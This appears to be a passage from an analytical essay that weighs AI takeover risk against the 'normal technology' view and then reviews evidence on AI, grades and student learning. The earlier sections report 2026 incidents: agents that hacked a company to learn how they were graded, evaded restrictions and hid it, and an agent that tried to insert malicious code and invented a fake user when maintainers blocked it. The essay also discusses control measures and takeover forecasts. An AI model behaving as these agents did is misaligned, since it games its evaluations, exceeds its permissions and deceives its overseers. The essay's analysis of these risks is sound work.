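The second part is that people have many ways to control AI besides approving its every action. They can monitor it, audit it, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a limit, and give it access only to what a task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of such control. In the *Guide* they add that many of the limits should be outside the AI system, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design.

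They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability has to turn into power. They think the first of the four premises leaves out a step, because abilities give a machine power only if people also give it money, access and authority. They reject the fourth because they expect people to refuse, and they regard the second as a manageable nuisance.

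### Replies to the normal-technology view

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment (giving the system the right goals). Another critic, oliviahelens, suspects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it refutes the essay no better than calling the warnings propaganda refutes them.

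A stronger reply is that a takeover could begin inside an AI company, where staff use new systems before hospitals and factories adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the risks come much more from deploying AI than from developing it. Yet the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test from which agents can reach the internet is already a deployment, and that OpenAI neglected the kind of limit they recommend. That is fair, but it means their safeguards depend on how well people set them up.

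They have since developed the view further. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they proposed strengthening society's defences instead of restricting what companies may release. They acknowledged that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, which is awkward for a view that relies so much on institutions. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, an essay in which they respond to the summer's break-ins and look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers.

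In a July conference talk in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan said that the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". People on the other side expect one. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, they think AI that can write its own code will start improving itself in a repeating cycle. Narayanan explained in the talk why he wasn't worried about that. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a discontinuity will happen, and Affleck's remark about computing doesn't help to answer that.

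### The evidence from 2026

In August, the evaluation group METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents appear to have been trying to learn how the test was graded, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Futrelle reports. She feared that later groups of agents would hide their tracks better, so there might not be another warning as clear.

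In Toronto, Christiano described a second case. The UK's AI Security Institute had given a challenge to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. When the project's maintainers blocked it, the agent invented a user to support its request, Field reports.

Some critics think the language used about these events is misleading. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes a post in which the neuroscientist Anil Seth accepted that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things" but called a popular retelling about secret AI "civilizations" dangerously misleading. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from decisions made by the company's managers.

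They are right that people are responsible for the harm an AI system does, but the public still needs to know that the system can do harm.

The incidents support the second premise quite well, because agents that hack a company to find out how they are being graded are pursuing a goal their makers did not intend. They give the third some support, since the agents evaded restrictions and hid that they had done so. They give the first much less support. Futrelle notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Nothing in either case suggests that the agents were trying to harm people.

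### What the estimates rest on

Christiano began the first Toronto lecture by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in a podcast interview, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. The figures are consistent because he thinks the risk is higher if companies race and that much of it lies in the later years. A steady risk of 10 percent a year would add up to only about 27 percent over three years. Wells's subheading, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim than the remarks Wells quotes.

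Hinton offered no number in the accounts of the lectures. He said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared controlling it to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his figure in September, when he supported Jacob Coxon's warning. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has given estimates between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker.

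*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in late 2023. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Whose estimate | What would happen | By when | Probability |
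|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development continues at full speed | Within three years | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Alexander | AI causes human extinction | No date | 20% to 33% |
| Median researcher in the 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No date | 5% |

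These people are estimating different events over different periods, so their numbers can't be averaged or ranked. The survey is also three years old, and most of the people invited didn't take part. Its own results show how rough such figures are. When Grace and colleagues asked other participants specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was higher, at 10 percent. Taken literally, the two medians are inconsistent, because a disaster can't be more likely from one particular cause than from all causes combined.

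Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the estimates vary so much because forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but forecasters have no past AI takeovers to count and no precise model of a future one.

Moderate disagreements about each step then lead to very different estimates of the risk of extinction. There are five steps if the move from takeover to extinction is added to the four premises. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, arrives at about a 3 percent chance of extinction. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance arrives at about 33 percent, which is more than ten times as high. No existing data could show which of them is right.

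Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is good, but it doesn't make the risk negligible, since the astronomers took a 2 percent chance seriously enough to keep measuring.

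The lack of a firm basis is as much a problem for Affleck as for Christiano. Affleck's statement "That's not going to happen" is also a probability estimate, roughly zero, and he has given less argument for it than most of the people in the table have given for theirs.

Most Americans don't share his confidence. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The poll measures worry rather than probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could sensibly answer "somewhat concerned". Affleck expects people to lose their fear once they try the tools. Two in five American adults were already using generative AI by August 2024, and the fear was still widespread two years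 later. However, the 73 percent includes people who never use AI, so regular users may still be less worried than everyone else.

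## Whether students are becoming dependent on AI

Affleck's own worries about AI concern things that may already be happening in classrooms, so researchers can test them now. At Screentime he mentioned "learned helplessness" and a 30 percent rise over three years in the number of As that colleges give. A survey by the education company Chegg found that 80 percent of undergraduates in rich countries used AI in their studies, and later polls put the British figure at 94 percent, according to an Economist article quoted in Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026). Students who use AI are dependent on it only if they can't do the work, or won't try, without it.

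### Where the 30 percent comes from

Affleck gave no source, but the number and the period match *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026). Igor Chirikov works at the University of California, Berkeley, but he studied grades from an unnamed selective public university in Texas. He used about 507,000 autumn-term grades from 319 courses between 2018 and 2025.

Chirikov used each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, to calculate what share of the required tasks were writing or coding, the work AI does best. He then compared how grades changed after ChatGPT in courses with many such tasks and courses with few. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the courses equally, such as a general softening of standards.

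He estimated that the share of As rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. The famous figure of about 30 percent comes from dividing those 13 points by the 44 percent of grades that were As in 2022. It therefore compares two extremes, and in the average course only 24 percent of the tasks were writing or coding. Across all 319 courses, As rose from 44.0 percent of grades in 2022 to 47.8 percent in 2025, an increase of about 9 percent.

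Affleck's claim about colleges in general is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported by this study. In May, Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) still included the qualification, reporting a 30 percent rise in A grades in classes where AI is useful and flat grades where it isn't. Chirikov also exaggerated when he told Axios, "We have a C student who is now an A student." His estimates show mainly A-minus and B-plus grades turning into As, with no statistically clear change in the number of Cs.

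His evidence on why grades rose is more useful. If AI had taught students more, or if better students had moved into the writing courses, grades should have risen whether courses relied on homework or exams. In courses where homework counted for relatively little, the extra rise in As was under 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Where homework counted for more than about 30 percent of the final grade, the rise was about 18 points. The most likely explanation is that students used AI to do some of their homework.

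### The older rise in grades

A grades were becoming more common long before students had chatbots. Chirikov cites Harvard, where they rose from 24 percent of grades in 2005 to 60.2 percent in 2025. ChatGPT existed for only the last three of those years. Older explanations for the rise include lecturers who grade leniently because their careers depend partly on student evaluations, and colleges that want their graduates to look good to employers.

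A second study suggests a smaller contribution from AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest and measured how much of each course's grade came from work students could do unsupervised. After ChatGPT's release, average grades rose only 0.01 to 0.07 points more in courses graded entirely on such work than in courses with none of it. Grades were on a 4-point scale, where a B is about 0.3 points above a B-minus.

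Zumel Dumlao and colleagues give a range because the pandemic had also disrupted grading, and nobody knows how much of that disruption remained in 2023. Their estimates for As alone run from 3 to 11 percentage points, and the upper end isn't far from Chirikov's 13. But As had long been increasing in the take-home courses before ChatGPT, so the researchers don't treat the rise as a reliable effect of AI.

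They also checked whether grades still reflected ability. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, averaged about 0.21 more grade points. That link has weakened somewhat in general, but not detectably more in the take-home courses, where one would expect AI to make strong and weak students harder to tell apart.

AI has probably raised grades in some courses that rely on written homework, though the size of the effect is unsettled. These grades reflect the work students handed in, so finding out what students can do without AI requires testing them without it.

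### What learned helplessness is

The term comes from experiments that the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967. They strapped dogs into harnesses and gave them electric shocks. Some dogs could stop the shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each of these dogs had a partner that received the same shocks but whose panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Most of the dogs that had controlled the shocks, or never had any, soon learned to jump, but most of the dogs whose panels had done nothing put up with the shocks.

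Since the paired dogs had suffered equally, the pain alone couldn't explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016, after decades of research on the brain, they decided this was nearly backwards. They now argued that passivity is an animal's unlearned reaction to prolonged bad events, and that an animal can learn that it has control, which protects it from giving up later.

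A student with a chatbot is in almost the opposite position from those dogs, because she gets what she asks for. A closer match would be a student who writes her own essays, sees classmates get better grades for AI-written ones, and decides that effort is pointless. The 2016 version of the theory gives Affleck a better argument. If children learn that they have control by struggling with something and succeeding, a machine that does the hard part for them might keep them from learning it. That is speculative, though, because the theory is based on experiments with electric shocks, not schoolwork.

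Affleck may have meant something more ordinary. A student who gets a chatbot to solve her quadratic equations is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do some of the thinking, as people do when they let a phone store numbers for them. If she could solve the equations in March but can't in September, she has lost a skill. At school, the greater danger is probably that she never learns it. If her teacher had banned AI, she was cheating, even if she could have done the work herself. She is helpless in the psychologists' sense only if she leaves the exam page blank because she thinks trying won't help.

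Since Affleck went straight on to "responsible use", he probably meant offloading that leaves students unable to work alone. Chirikov's grade data are evidence of offloading, some of which was presumably cheating. There is much less evidence that students have become unable to work alone. Petrova (2026), in *How the use of artificial intelligence harms college students' ability to learn*, describes a survey that linked unreflective reliance on AI to lower academic confidence and less drive to succeed. But students who already lack confidence may be more likely to rely on AI, and a survey can't easily show which came first.

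### Taking the chatbot away

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had no AI. A second had a tutor built on GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer. A third had a version instructed to help students find the answer themselves, according to Tech & Learning.

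Both tutors raised students' practice scores, the ordinary one by 48 percent and the one with safeguards by 127 percent. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary tutor did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, and they didn't realise they had learned less. Students who had used the safeguarded tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the safeguards prevented the harm, but the higher practice scores led to little or no improvement on the exam.

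This is good evidence that offloading can stop a skill from forming. It doesn't show lasting dependence, because the students used the tools for only six hours and might have caught up within a week.

Most of the later trials report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread around the average. If a class's test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, about two thirds of the students score between 45 and 75. In that class, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 points, which would move an average student ahead of roughly 60 percent of the class. A loss of 0.37 is about 5.5 points, which would leave an average student ahead of only 36 percent.

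*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that comes with the practice exercises of the education charity Khan Academy. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain and about the same as with the exercises alone. Students were unlikely to become dependent on the tutor because they used it so little. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised. Their messages were mostly bare answers or suggested prompts they had clicked on.

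The most alarming result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students in total, to add an AI tutor to their course websites or go without one. Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

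The education professor Brendan Bartanen found a serious problem with reading this as dependence. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), he notes that only about 15 percent of the students with access to the tutor used it, and 40 percent of those had a single session. Across all the courses, grades fell by an average of 0.29. For the users alone to have caused that, their grades would have had to fall by almost two standard deviations. A few questions to a chatbot can't plausibly cause a drop that large, which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent.

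Something else may have lowered the grades. Students might have taken the official tutor as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, or the instructors in the two groups might have differed by chance, which happens easily with only 30 instructors. Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings. That goes a little too far, since participation fell a lot, but the findings are poor evidence of how using a tutor affects a student.

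### Why the trials disagree

Teachers had more control in some of the successful trials. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let university instructors invent their own uses of AI, such as coaches that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. In supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the calculation method. The typical school intervention raises scores by about 0.10, according to research they cite. But the true effect in this trial could be from almost nothing to more than half a standard deviation, and the trial was too small to show which uses of AI worked.

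*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in British secondary schools in which expert tutors checked every AI-drafted message before students saw it. Students with this help solved 66.2 percent of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those with human tutors alone. The trial had only 165 students, and two companies with an interest in the product ran it.

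But supervision isn't always enough. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues put human tutors beside primary-school children to keep them working with an AI reading program. The children used it more, but their reading didn't improve. Instructors' control over a tool also makes little difference if they leave the default setting on. At Maryland, instructors could choose the course materials and switch the tutor to a mode that guided students towards answers, but only two had it in that mode at the end of term.

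The tool's design also matters, as Bastani's two tutors show, but withholding help doesn't always work better. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read on their own first. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to wait.

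Their 334 students were preparing for an exam that rewarded good results, so they had good reason to learn from the tutor, whereas a teenager with homework due tomorrow mostly wants to finish it. This difference in motive probably explains more than the safeguards do. This explanation also fits a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT as a shortcut unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use (Medzerian, 2025, *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning*).

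The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues left out classes where students could have used AI in the exam. The Maryland researchers used final course grades, which can include credit for homework and participation. Students who ask a chatbot a question instead of posting it on the course website might lose participation credit and get lower grades, even if they know just as much. In Texas, grades probably rose without students knowing more. Grades can mislead in either direction, so results from supervised exams deserve more weight.

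In the trials that ran for a whole term or year, students in the control groups could still use ChatGPT on their own, so those trials test what a school's tutor adds when students already have access to chatbots. Riley (2026) notes in *The 50 Percent Problem* that schools have always struggled to get students to use educational software, but nobody has to persuade them to use generative AI. Affleck should probably worry most about the chatbot on his children's phones, and the closest test of its effects comes from the students in Turkey who had the unrestricted chatbot.

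### A danger at school and a tool at work

Affleck fears reliance on AI in the classroom but calls it a tool on a film set. These views are compatible if what matters is whether the user already has the skill. A teacher assigns a fifteen-year-old an essay on *Macbeth* so that the student learns by writing it. If AI writes the essay, the exercise has failed, however good the result. Film audiences want the finished film, and they don't mind if the editor learned nothing from using AI to remove a wire from a shot.

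An expert can also judge what the software produces. A cinematographer who has lit hundreds of rooms will notice that window light is coming from the wrong side, while a beginner may accept the shot because it looks expensive. Affleck had directed several films before he trained his first model, so he may well be right that the tools haven't made him helpless.

But not every professional is an expert. In a randomised trial described by FutureEd, students felt less motivated to learn when their teachers had access to an AI assistant. The harm was greatest among students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with, and those students also scored lower in their final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suggested that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch". This supports the idea that skill protects people, and it also shows that professionals can rely on AI in ways that hurt others.

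Many people on film crews are still learning. An assistant editor who sorts the day's footage learns which takes will cut together, and a junior effects artist who traces actors' outlines for a year learns how hair and motion blur behave at an edge. The work is dull, but it trains them while they are paid. Govaere warned that when software takes over the simplest shots, this training is also lost.

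Affleck could answer that some drudgery teaches nothing. Editors once cut and taped strips of film by hand, and few people think today's editors are worse for never having done it. Beginners who start with AI may develop a different kind of judgment by checking hundreds of shots instead of tracing ten. An experiment like Bastani's could test this by having trainee effects artists work with AI for six months and then repair a shot without it.

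Affleck's remark that people stop fearing AI once they use it is harder to reconcile with his worry about school. Students use AI as much as almost anyone, and their use of it is what worries him. The Turkish students were happy with their chatbot but didn't notice what they hadn't learned, and a young assistant on a film might miss the same thing.

"Responsible use" would be a reasonable rule for both schools and filmmaking if Affleck applied it to his own trade. A production could, for instance, have trainees finish some routine shots by hand, though that would use up some of the time and money the software is supposed to save.
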